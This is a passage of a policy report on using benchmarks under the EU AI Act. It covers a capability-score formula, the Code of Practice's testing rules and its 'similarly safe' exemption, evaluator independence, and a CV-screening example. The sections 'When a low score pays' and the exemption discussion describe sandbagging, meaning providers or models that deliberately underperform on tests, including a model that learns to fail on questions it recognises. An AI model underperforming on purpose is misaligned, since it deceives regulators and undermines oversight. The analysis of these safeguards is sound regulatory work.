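Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how a regulator could measure high-impact capabilities with existing tests. They belonged to a pool of 15 outside experts at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but their study does not represent the Commission's position. Hobbhahn is now on the scientific panel, according to the Commission's list of members.

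The researchers wanted tests that the field generally accepts, and they used more than 100 citations as a rough sign of acceptance. Each test should measure general ability or add a skill that the others miss. It should cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than about three days. Providers may have to test their own models, so the questions should be public. A test is saturated, and therefore excluded, if the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.

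They suggested six benchmarks and tried out four of them on 33 models in early 2025.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Best score in the trial | Researchers' view of saturation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions with ten options each | 81% | Possibly close |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer very hard science questions | 72% | Clearly not saturated |
| MATH level 5 | Solve the hardest of five levels of maths problems | 95% | Apparently not saturated |
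| HumanEval | Write short programs | 97% | Plausibly saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of 500 tasks) | Fix faults in real software | Not run | Not discussed |
| MLE-bench (a "lite" selection) | Do machine learning engineering | Not run | Not discussed |

The regulator would have every model answer the academics' questions under the same conditions, and would not use published ranks. On the first four tests, the model reasons step by step and gets no worked examples. It takes MMLU-Pro once and the others three times each, and the regulator averages the three results for each test. For the last two, the model gets at least a command line, a Python tool and a code-editing tool.

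Test conditions need to be fixed because, according to Hobbhahn and colleagues, most of the best MMLU-Pro results came from elaborate set-ups, such as giving a model 32 worked examples and then eight attempts at each question. A leaderboard that lists such a result next to one from a simple set-up may still interest programmers, but it can't show which model crosses a legal threshold.

### From four scores to one

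Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the rest. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, uses this pattern to combine the scores into a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret that sum, the first principal component, as general capability. In their trial it accounted for 69% of the variation, so it left out nearly a third of the differences between models.

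To calculate a model's score, they take its result *x* on each test, subtract the average *m* of the 33 models and divide by their spread *s*, so that an easy test and a hard one become comparable. They multiply each answer by the weight *p* from the analysis and add them up:

Score = Σ *p* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

With the numbers from the trial, this simplifies to:

Score = 2.60 *M* + 3.27 *G* + 2.30 *L* + 1.98 *H* − 5.25

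*M*, *G*, *L* and *H* stand for the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, as fractions between 0 and 1. For the threshold, the researchers used the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was 0.99. Here is how two invented models would compare with it:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
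| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Model B (invented) | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For Model A, the sum is 1.95 + 1.80 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.66, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities. Model B would not. The published formula gives 0.98 for GPT-4o because the researchers rounded the weights for display. GPT-4o would narrowly miss the threshold it is used to set, so an official version of the formula would need more decimal places.

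The weights hardly matter, since the four tests contribute almost equally. A plain average of the four results puts the same nine of the 33 models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, which seems better for a regulator because a provider can check an average without knowing statistics.

The choice of reference model matters far more. The researchers call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and write that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Using o1-preview, an early version of o1, would have put the threshold at 2.79. Only two of the 33 models would have reached it, and Model A would have been well below. No benchmark can determine where the threshold belongs, and the researchers leave that decision to the authority, to be made on legal, policy and risk grounds.

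The order of the models hardly changed when random errors of typically 2.5 percentage points were added to the results (a rank correlation of 0.97). Leaving out any one test still gave a correlation of at least 0.91. But a provider near the threshold cares about a single comparison rather than the whole order. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have brought it level with GPT-4o.

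To save money, the researchers suggest testing in three steps, with cut-offs they call illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no more tests. The second step has cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, and only models that pass these take the remaining tests and get an overall score. In the trial, the first step alone would have excused 19 of the 33 models from further testing, and none of the 19 had an overall score above the threshold for systemic risk.

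However, one of the 19 was DeepSeek-R1, which came third from last, with 7% on GPQA-diamond, because it kept reaching its output limit before it gave an answer. A regulator who saw only the scores would have taken it for a weak model. The table also has Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, at 73.3% on the hardest maths problems, just ahead of o1-preview at 73.0%. The Llama score can't be right, and it may be one of the few missing results that the researchers filled in by statistical estimate. They describe the trial as a proof of concept with many known failures, and disclosed the problem with R1 themselves.

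### When a low score pays

R1's bad result was an accident, but another provider might score badly on purpose. Developers usually gain from high leaderboard scores, so the usual worry is that they will inflate them. When benchmarks help determine which models pose systemic risk, however, a high score brings extra duties, and a provider just above the threshold would benefit from sandbagging.

Model A would have to lose 0.67 points to fall below the threshold. To lose them on GPQA-diamond alone, it would have to drop from 55% to about 34%, which somebody might notice. The easiest place to cheat is the first step of the three-step screen, which is also the step that saves the most money. If Model A scored 64% on MMLU-Pro instead of 75%, testing would stop there, even though the full formula would still have given it 1.37.

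Hobbhahn and colleagues expect two kinds of cheating. A provider could train its model to do worse, or it could run the test in a way that doesn't bring out the model's full ability. They propose several safeguards:

- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical checks and whistleblowers could expose those who do.
- The regulator gives exact instructions for running each test, and perhaps the software too.
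- The regulator may keep hidden test sets of its own.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods that the provider says it used, the regulator's result prevails.

Reputation can also put pressure on providers, since customers may avoid a model with poor scores, but only if they see those scores. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers send their notifications and requests for reassessment to the AI Office through a platform that keeps them confidential. A provider could submit a weak result there and advertise a strong one from a different set-up. Public leaderboards would help, because a model that scores much higher on an independent site than in its provider's filing deserves a second test.

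The rule that the regulator's better result prevails is the strongest of these safeguards, but it applies only to the provider's stated methods. If a provider openly gives its coding agent only minimal tools, a better result with better tools doesn't automatically count. Rerunning the test also fails if the model has learned to underperform on questions it recognises, since it would underperform for the regulator too. Hidden questions should help, at least until models learn to recognise their style.

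Inflated scores would also remain a problem. Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, could raise a model's score above the threshold even if the model lacked the matching capabilities. Its provider would then have to convince the Commission that the scores it had advertised were too high.

### Adding tests for danger

General ability is only a rough guide to danger, because a model could be mediocre overall and still give useful help with a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, therefore proposes that either high capability or a demonstrated tendency to cause harm could put a model in the systemic-risk class.

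Testing would have two tiers. The first would apply cheap capability tests to every general-purpose model, along with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control, possibly in simulated chats with users. Models that score low and show no warning signs would normally need no further testing. Models above a capability threshold, and those meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, would go on to the second tier, which has more expensive tests for particular dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

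The quick checks in the first tier don't cover weapons or cyberattacks, so a mediocre model with dangerous knowledge of biology could leave the process before anybody tested for that knowledge, unless its provider intended it for a sensitive field. The second trigger is supposed to catch such models. Adding a short biology and cybersecurity check to the first tier would help, at some extra cost.

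Safety tests are also less mature. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations but notes that many are very narrow and that many include questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He considers the tests for cybersecurity fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. He also wants human experts to attack the models, because fixed questions can't anticipate every misuse. In the second tier, providers would want their models to look safe, so they would again have a reason to seek flattering scores.

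The present law probably does not allow a safety score to trigger classification as a systemic-risk model. Article 51 concerns high-impact capabilities or something equivalent, and Annex XIII refers to evaluations "of capabilities" and has no criterion for harmful tendencies. Until the Commission amends the annex, which it has the power to do, a bad safety result is better used in a qualified alert, which the panel can base on a concrete risk alone.

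### The proposal at the end of 2026

The four tests in the formula have quickly become less useful. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH level 5, so neither test can distinguish much between today's leading models. MMLU-Pro scores were possibly near their ceiling then. GPQA-diamond had the most room for improvement, but models have probably closed most of that gap in the nearly two years since. SWE-bench Verified was harder, but some of its tasks have turned out to be faulty.

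Under the researchers' definition of saturation, benchmarks would stay in the set too long. The three best HumanEval scores in their trial were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. None is within a point of the maximum, so HumanEval would have stayed even though the researchers suspected that it no longer distinguished the best models.

Suppose every leading model now scores at least 95% on all four tests. Their overall scores would then lie between 4.39 and the maximum of 4.90. Whether a model crossed a threshold in that range would depend largely on a few badly labelled questions. The tests could still show that a model is *not* among the most advanced, since one that scores 70% where all the leaders score 95% is clearly behind, unless its score was deliberately held down.

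Hobbhahn and colleagues foresaw that the tests would become outdated and recommended updating them, along with the thresholds and instructions, every six months. That pace is about right for the technology but much too fast for the legal procedure. Under Article 51, the Commission supplements benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each act and can extend this by another three, so scrutiny alone could last until the next update was due. Appointing the scientific panel took almost a year from the call for applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission could instead publish the list of tests as guidance, which is quicker to change but doesn't bind providers.

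The European Commission does not appear to have adopted the formula, the set of tests or the three-step screen. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge advice from the Joint Research Centre's experts but use training compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. They call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable approach for now. A footnote says the Commission may take benchmarks into account for that question in future. Article 51, as amended up to July 2026, still has the 10^25 presumption and names no test, score or reference model. The scientific panel could revive the idea, since its tasks include helping to develop benchmarks.

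For now, a public leaderboard result can serve as screening evidence that gives a panel member a reason to prepare an alert or the AI Office a reason to rerun a provider's tests. A low rank proves little, because the provider may have wanted it. Results from a rerun under fixed conditions can also serve as supporting evidence in the overall assessment under Annex XIII. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so these results are especially useful for comparing models, as long as the tests still distinguish between the most advanced ones. No benchmark score is conclusive. Even if the Commission adopted a benchmark threshold, meeting it would probably create a presumption that the provider could try to rebut, as the compute threshold does.

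## The EU Code of Practice: outside tests and who may run them

The AI Act covers the testing of systemic-risk models in a few sentences, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Public benchmarks matter most in the part of the Code that lets a provider skip outside testing if a new model scores no higher than an older one. Some of the people who run leaderboards could not meet the strict rules on who may do outside testing.

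### What the Act requires

The European Commission's current text of *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that covers how it tested the model and what the results were. The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

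Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation. For ordinary general-purpose models, the list includes the architecture, training data, computing power and energy use, but does not specify any type of test. For models with systemic risk, the provider must add a detailed description of its evaluation strategies and results, based on "available public evaluation protocols and tools or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies". It must also state its criteria and metrics, explain how it looked for limitations, and describe any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

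This is the closest the Act comes to encouraging providers to use public benchmarks in a compliance file, though the words "or otherwise" let them use private tests instead. A provider can run a protocol or tool itself, whereas a leaderboard rank is only the result of someone else running it. Downloading a public benchmark, running it and reporting the settings therefore fits the wording well, but copying a rank from a website leaves out most of what the annex requires.

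The duty to test models with systemic risk comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Popular old benchmarks are standardised, but it's hard to see how a saturated one could reflect the state of the art.

### What a provider gains by following the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

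Following the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a technical standard that a European body adopts at the Commission's request. Both articles reserve the presumption for those standards. The legal commentary site Technology's Legal Edge also takes this view, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Code's legal effect as a presumption of conformity.

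A provider that follows the Code has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can find that evidence insufficient without having to rebut a presumption of compliance.

Signing is still worthwhile. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 confirming that the Code meets the requirements of both articles. Providers that don't follow the Code must show that they comply by other adequate means and, according to a European Commission FAQ, explain why those means are adequate. In the FAQ, the Commission also promised that during the first year, which ended in August 2026, the AI Office would assume good faith if signatories had not yet implemented everything.

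### The Code's standard for tests

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would need it. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

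For each risk, signatories must run tests that are at least state of the art. The permitted methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Signatories must also include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour. A fixed list of questions can't do that, so benchmarks alone are not enough for the full assessment before release.

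Appendix 3 sets the standard for these tests:

- *Internal validity.* The result should be as accurate as possible within the test itself. Providers can show this with large samples, repeated runs and precautions against contamination.
- *External validity.* A provider might support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.
- *Reproducibility.* Other people should get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.
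- *Elicitation.* The testers must try to bring out the model's full ability and minimise the risk of sandbagging. They have to match the skills of the likely attackers and the tools the model will have in use.
- *People and resources.* The testing team needs relevant expertise, enough computing power and adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

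A well-run academic leaderboard can do better than many companies on reproducibility, because anybody can download the questions and rerun the test. It will usually do badly on elicitation, because its operator gives every model the same instructions and tools to keep the comparison fair. A signatory has to adapt them to the model, and perhaps retrain it, to find out how much that model can do. Operators also tend to test the version on sale, which may refuse dangerous requests. A low score for cyberattacks could then mean either that the model can't carry out attacks or that it declined to.

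Even so, a public result can be useful at several stages.

| Stage | Possible use of a public benchmark or ranking | Main condition in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Quick check at a set point, such as after a certain amount of training | These lighter tests need not meet Appendix 3 |
| Background research | Finding out what other models on the market can do | Depth of research must suit the risk |
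| Full assessment before release | One test among several | Appendix 3 applies, and open-ended testing is compulsory |
| Comparison with an older model | Showing that the new model is no more capable | The "similarly safe" conditions |
| After release | Community tests and public leaderboards | Signatories must consider them but may choose other methods |

The last row contains the Code's only mention of public leaderboards, as one of eleven examples of ways to monitor a model after release.

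For results that go into the full assessment, the Model Report that the provider sends to the AI Office must also explain how the provider ran and scored each relevant test and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. A leaderboard that publishes only scores can't supply those samples.

### Skipping outside tests for a "similarly safe" model

Signatories normally need independent outsiders to test a model before release. They don't if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a model might need outside tests for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. It has three conditions, all of which the model must meet:

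1. The provider, having looked for risks, does not "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
2. The provider compares the two models on "relevant at least state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks", some for general capabilities and some for the particular risk. The new model's scores must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability "that result in no material increase in the systemic risk". It must have run the benchmarks "pursuant to Measure 3.2", the Code's general rule on model evaluations.
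3. There are "no known differences" in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably lead to "a material increase in the systemic risk", and "no other reasonable grounds" to think that the risk has materially increased.

The reference model must also either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and have its Model Report with the AI Office. There must be no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The provider also needs "sufficient visibility" into how the reference model works, which is assumed if the provider developed it.

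The visibility condition rules out most comparisons on a public leaderboard. Google can't use a ranking that puts its new model below one of OpenAI's, because Google doesn't know enough about how OpenAI built and protected that model. An open model from another company is a possible reference, but the provider would need all the information required for a full assessment, which includes more than the downloadable parameters. Most providers will compare a new model with one of their own.

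The benchmark condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a provider tests both models on 200 cyberattack tasks. The old model completes 62% and the new one 60%, so the new one appears to be slightly less dangerous. But if the two sets of results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200) ≈ 0.096,

or nearly 10 percentage points. The new model could easily be several points better. To reduce the margin to two points, the provider would need about 4,600 tasks. It could manage with fewer if both models tended to fail on the same tasks, because it could then compare them task by task. Still, a benchmark that is "light-weight" will often have a margin of error that is far from "negligible".

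Under the Code, signatories must allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This is best read to mean that, on a small test, the new model should score clearly below the old one before its provider claims the exemption. A tie on a saturated benchmark should count as very weak evidence for the exemption.

Like the classification rules, the exemption gives providers a reason to want low scores. A provider that successfully claims it for a risk does not have to find outside evaluators for that risk before release or give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the claim succeeds for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly Model Report updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. A provider that held back its new model's performance would therefore avoid the outside evaluators and researchers most likely to notice.

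As safeguards, Measure 3.2 incorporates Appendix 3, including its rules on elicitation, and the provider must justify its claim in the Model Report. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. A public leaderboard showing the new model clearly ahead of the reference model would also give the AI Office a reason to ask questions.

This exemption probably won't cover a company's most advanced new models, which normally score higher than their predecessors on at least some tests. It is better suited to smaller, cheaper versions and minor updates.

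### Who counts as independent

The provider chooses one group of outside evaluators, and the Commission appoints another. The rules for the two are different.

Under the Code, a provider may hire only evaluators who qualify as "independent external" evaluators. These are people or organisations that have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider or its affiliates and reach their conclusions free from its control. They need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need to access. The Code does not define how much income from a provider makes an evaluator financially dependent on it.

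In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively planned for 15 July, to advise the AI Office on independence and qualification requirements for these hired evaluators. The call excluded experts whom the Commission itself appoints.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint experts to do the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out how it must judge their independence. It has to consider:

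- ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- contracts with the provider under investigation or any other provider, going back at least 12 months
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission.

None of these automatically bars an expert from appointment. The expert must declare any interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, keep sensitive information confidential and maintain suitable security. The provider may object in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise.

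The two sets of rules can lead to different answers about whether the same evaluator is independent. Suppose a testing firm earns most of its income from OpenAI. Under the Code, it may still count as independent when Google hires it, since it doesn't depend on Google. If the Commission wanted the same firm to examine a Google model, the Commission would have to consider the firm's OpenAI contracts. The stricter rule makes sense, because a firm that relies on one AI company could benefit from being hard on a rival.

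Appointed experts can also get much better access. The Commission can demand the same access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and source code. It can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity.

### A university lab and an anonymous group

Most leaderboard operators have never had to answer questions about their owners or security. A university lab could answer them with some effort, but an anonymous volunteer group could answer almost none of them.

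| Criterion | University lab | Anonymous volunteer group |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and management | Usually clear, though a spin-off company or a donor's seat on a board needs checking | Nobody outside can tell who controls it |
| Staff | Researchers may also work or do internships at AI companies, and should disclose this | A member could work for the company whose model is under test |
| Resources | Company grants and free computing power may create dependence | The sources of money and computing power may be unknown |
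| Contracts over at least 12 months | The university can search its records | The group can't make a declaration that anyone can check |
| Confidentiality | The university can sign an agreement, but students and visitors must be bound by it too | There may be no legal body to sign or to hold responsible |
| Security | Achievable, though shared accounts and open networks may be unsuitable | Hard to guarantee on volunteers' own computers |
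| Expertise | Easy to show through doctorates, publications or widely used tests | Possibly excellent, but hard to verify without names |

A lab with a grant from Anthropic could probably still test a Google model for Google. To be appointed by the Commission, the lab would have to disclose the grant even for a Google model, and the Commission might decide that the grant was too small to matter.

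The anonymous group can't qualify as a group under either set of rules. The Code's definition covers only "a natural or legal person", and the Commission's experts have to sign a declaration of interest. Individual members could apply under their own names, or the group could register as an association and identify the people in it. Requiring identification seems reasonable for anyone who will handle an unreleased model with few safety restrictions. It would be excessive for people who only want to test a public version and publish the results, and the Code doesn't stop them.

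The Code offers named researchers model access and some protection when they publish, which is more useful to them than a formal title. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safety measures, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. If the researchers follow certain rules, the provider may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. The provider chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

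### Industry's objections to compulsory outside testing

Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access for evaluators, discuss two reasons why AI companies might resist it. The first is security. An outsider who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learns how to get round its safeguards, and might leak that knowledge or misuse the model. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally pass trade secrets between them.

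Charnock and colleagues reply that companies could let evaluators run advanced tests through a controlled interface without handing over the model. They also suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that expire, records of who opened which files, and rooms on company premises for reading sensitive documents. Other industries already use such methods. The researchers acknowledge that some of the more ambitious tools, which would let evaluators examine a model without exposing its secrets, must become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale.

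The second objection is that supervising outsiders takes staff time and may delay a release. Common standards would reduce the time spent negotiating terms, and a company could appoint one person to deal with evaluators. Both steps would help, but a proper test would still take weeks, and a company in a close race may consider even a few weeks' delay a serious disadvantage.

Charnock and colleagues also point out that companies often pay for outside assessments voluntarily, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the costs. This is the weakest part of their case, because a company that volunteers can choose the evaluator, the timing and the amount of access, and a compulsory scheme would take away some of those choices.

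Current practice shows why the terms matter. The evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that could help companies and regulators agree on what is adequate:

- The lowest lets evaluators put questions to the model and see its answers, with little background information. It might suit a minor update.
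- The middle level adds a limited view of the model's inner workings and substantial information about it. This would suit a release with much greater capabilities.
- The highest allows full inspection and retraining, for a model that is a leap beyond earlier ones or whose release depends on the test results.

The researchers interpret these levels as matching the Code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but the Code doesn't assign a particular kind of access to each term.

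The Code already makes some concessions to industry. A provider that can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one if it searched early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help. The exception for failed searches is necessary while there are few qualified evaluators, but the AI Office should check the terms that providers offer them. Otherwise, a provider could advertise a week's work with poor access and report that nobody suitable had applied.

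### How much of the Code public benchmarks cover

Permission to use public benchmarks helps little if they don't test for the right dangers. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked whether six of them do. They chose five from the tests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported for their models, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The six contain 194,955 questions, well over half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

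The researchers then sorted every question by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. One question could fall into several categories. Since no team could read nearly 200,000 questions, they used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. They had tested it and two other models on 597 questions that experts had already labelled. Gemini agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

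More than half of the questions concerned a tendency to make things up. There were 17 on CBRN weapons, 31 on cyberattacks, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research. Prandi and colleagues also worked out totals for the Code's four main risks by deciding which categories contribute to each. The "closest categories" column below leaves out categories only loosely connected to the risk.

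| Risk | Questions counted | Compared with all questions | In the closest categories | Main source of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 642 | False statements and social bias |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 | Harmful use of abilities, and lawlessness |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 | Lawlessness |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 | Mostly exam questions about ethical theories |

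The figure for manipulation is therefore misleading. The judge classed most of MMLU as a test of making things up, and the researchers counted that category towards manipulation, although a wrong answer to a history question is not manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The totals also count some questions more than once. On a stricter reading, these six benchmarks barely cover any of the four risks.

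The agreement scores overstate Gemini's reliability as a judge of rare subjects. The whole collection has only 17 CBRN questions, so the experts' sample of 597 probably contained none and couldn't be used to check whether Gemini recognises them. Gemini also missed about a quarter of the capability labels the experts gave, and it classified 9,502 questions as tests of handling images, sound or other media, although most were plain text. Prandi and colleagues argue that such errors can't explain gaps this large, and their argument is convincing for these six benchmarks.

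Public tests do exist for some of the Code's risks. The researchers' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but the researchers did not include it or any programming tests among the six. Their list covers 13 of the final Code's 14 capabilities, omitting the ability to cause serious and lasting violations of fundamental rights.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows what more specialised tests can do. Its Systemic Risk Index, which EuroSafeAI hosts, draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorts them by the Code's four risks. The researchers gave each item to 18 models in its original form, then reworded it in four ways and placed it in a simulated work situation. They left the original wording out of the final scores because of possible contamination.

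The models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted only the worst answer to each item instead of the average. This is a strong argument against relying on one run of one wording, especially for dangers where a single bad answer could matter. A person compared a sample of the altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, though the rate was lowest for manipulation.

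The index has weaknesses as compliance evidence. Users can choose how much a model's general capability should lower its score, using the formula

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*,

where *s* is the safety result, *c* is capability and *w* is the weight that the user picks. A model with a safety result of 80 and a capability of 60 scores 80 if *w* is 0, about 57 if it is 0.5, and 40 if it is 1. This is a sensible way to explore the data, but a provider could quote whichever version suits it.

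Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, marked the answers that had no fixed solution. Their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, ranked first and second among providers in the index. This may be a coincidence, since the judges agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but a judge from a company outside the ranking would be a better choice. Emmerson and colleagues say the index is not a complete measure of legal compliance. Its users may miss this, since only 10 of the 21 people in their survey reported understanding what the score does not represent.

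Under the Code, a public ranking is good screening evidence during development and when checking a provider's claim that a new model is "similarly safe". A public benchmark can support the full assessment if the provider or a qualified outsider runs it to the standard of Appendix 3 and other tests cover what it misses. It can also support the "similarly safe" exemption as comparative evidence if the reference model qualifies and the test is large enough to detect a meaningful difference. Even then, benchmark results are not conclusive, because they satisfy only one of the exemption's three conditions.

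## A hiring tool: from model rank to high-risk system

The Code of Practice is for companies that make general-purpose models. Many other companies buy a model and build a product on it, and they have different duties. For example, a hypothetical company sells CV-screening software that runs on another developer's language model. It chose the model because it ranked first on a public leaderboard, and its marketing team wants to include that rank in the compliance file.

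The tool compares each CV with the job description and recommends an interview or a rejection. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that filter job applications, so the tool is high-risk. The company is its provider because it sells the tool under its own name, even though somebody else trained the model. The company's duties start on 2 December 2027, or with the first significant design change if the tool is already on sale by then. Replacing the model could well count as a significant change, so a company that switches to each new top-ranked model may bring its tool under the rules.

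### Deciding what counts as a pass

Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the technical documentation must "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" with the Act. The leaderboard tested only the model, but the system here is the whole tool, which also includes the company's instructions to the model, the software that extracts text from CVs, and the cut-off for an interview.

Article 9 requires the company to test the tool before selling it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the tool's purpose. The company therefore has to decide which errors matter most. If the tool recommends an unqualified applicant, a recruiter will probably notice at the interview. If it rejects a qualified one, nobody may ever look at that CV again. The company sets two thresholds:

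- The tool must be right about at least 88% of applicants.
- It must reject no more than 15% of the qualified applicants in any age group.

The tool has to meet both after the company allows for a 95% margin of error. The Act supplies none of these numbers, so the company must be able to defend them. It should also date and sign the test plan before the first run, since it may later have to prove that it didn't choose the thresholds to fit the results.

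The leaderboard's operator also fixed a metric in advance, but chose it to compare models on general tasks. A good rank is a sensible reason to try a model, but it has no bearing on whether a 15% rate of wrongful rejection is acceptable.

### Whose CVs are in the test

Article 10 requires data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Its statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Lawyers may disagree about how much of this applies to a company that bought its model and did no training of its own, because the article has a lighter rule for systems developed without training, although that rule still covers the test data.

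The company collects 2,000 past job applications from its customers, covering the kinds of job and the languages that the tool will handle. Two recruiters judge each application afresh, without seeing names or dates of birth, and discuss the cases on which they disagree. The company uses their judgments as the right answers instead of the customers' old hiring decisions, because otherwise a tool that copied biased decisions would get full marks. A leaderboard of exam questions and programming tasks can't replace any of this work, since it contains no job applications.

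Checking for bias can require sensitive information. The company may use applicants' ages and sex under ordinary data protection rules, but ethnicity, religion and health are "special categories" with stronger protection. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data isn't enough. But the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and the data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". So it couldn't send applicants' ethnicity to volunteers who offered to run the test.

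### A high score with unequal errors

Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 applicants are under 50 and 400 are older, and that half of each group are qualified. The company tests the tool with the leaderboard's top model and again with the model in ninth place. These invented results show what can happen:

| Result | First-placed model | Ninth-placed model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants under 50 whom the tool rejects | 40 of 800 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
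| Qualified applicants of 50 or over whom the tool rejects | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Unqualified applicants under 50 whom the tool recommends | 64 of 800 (8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
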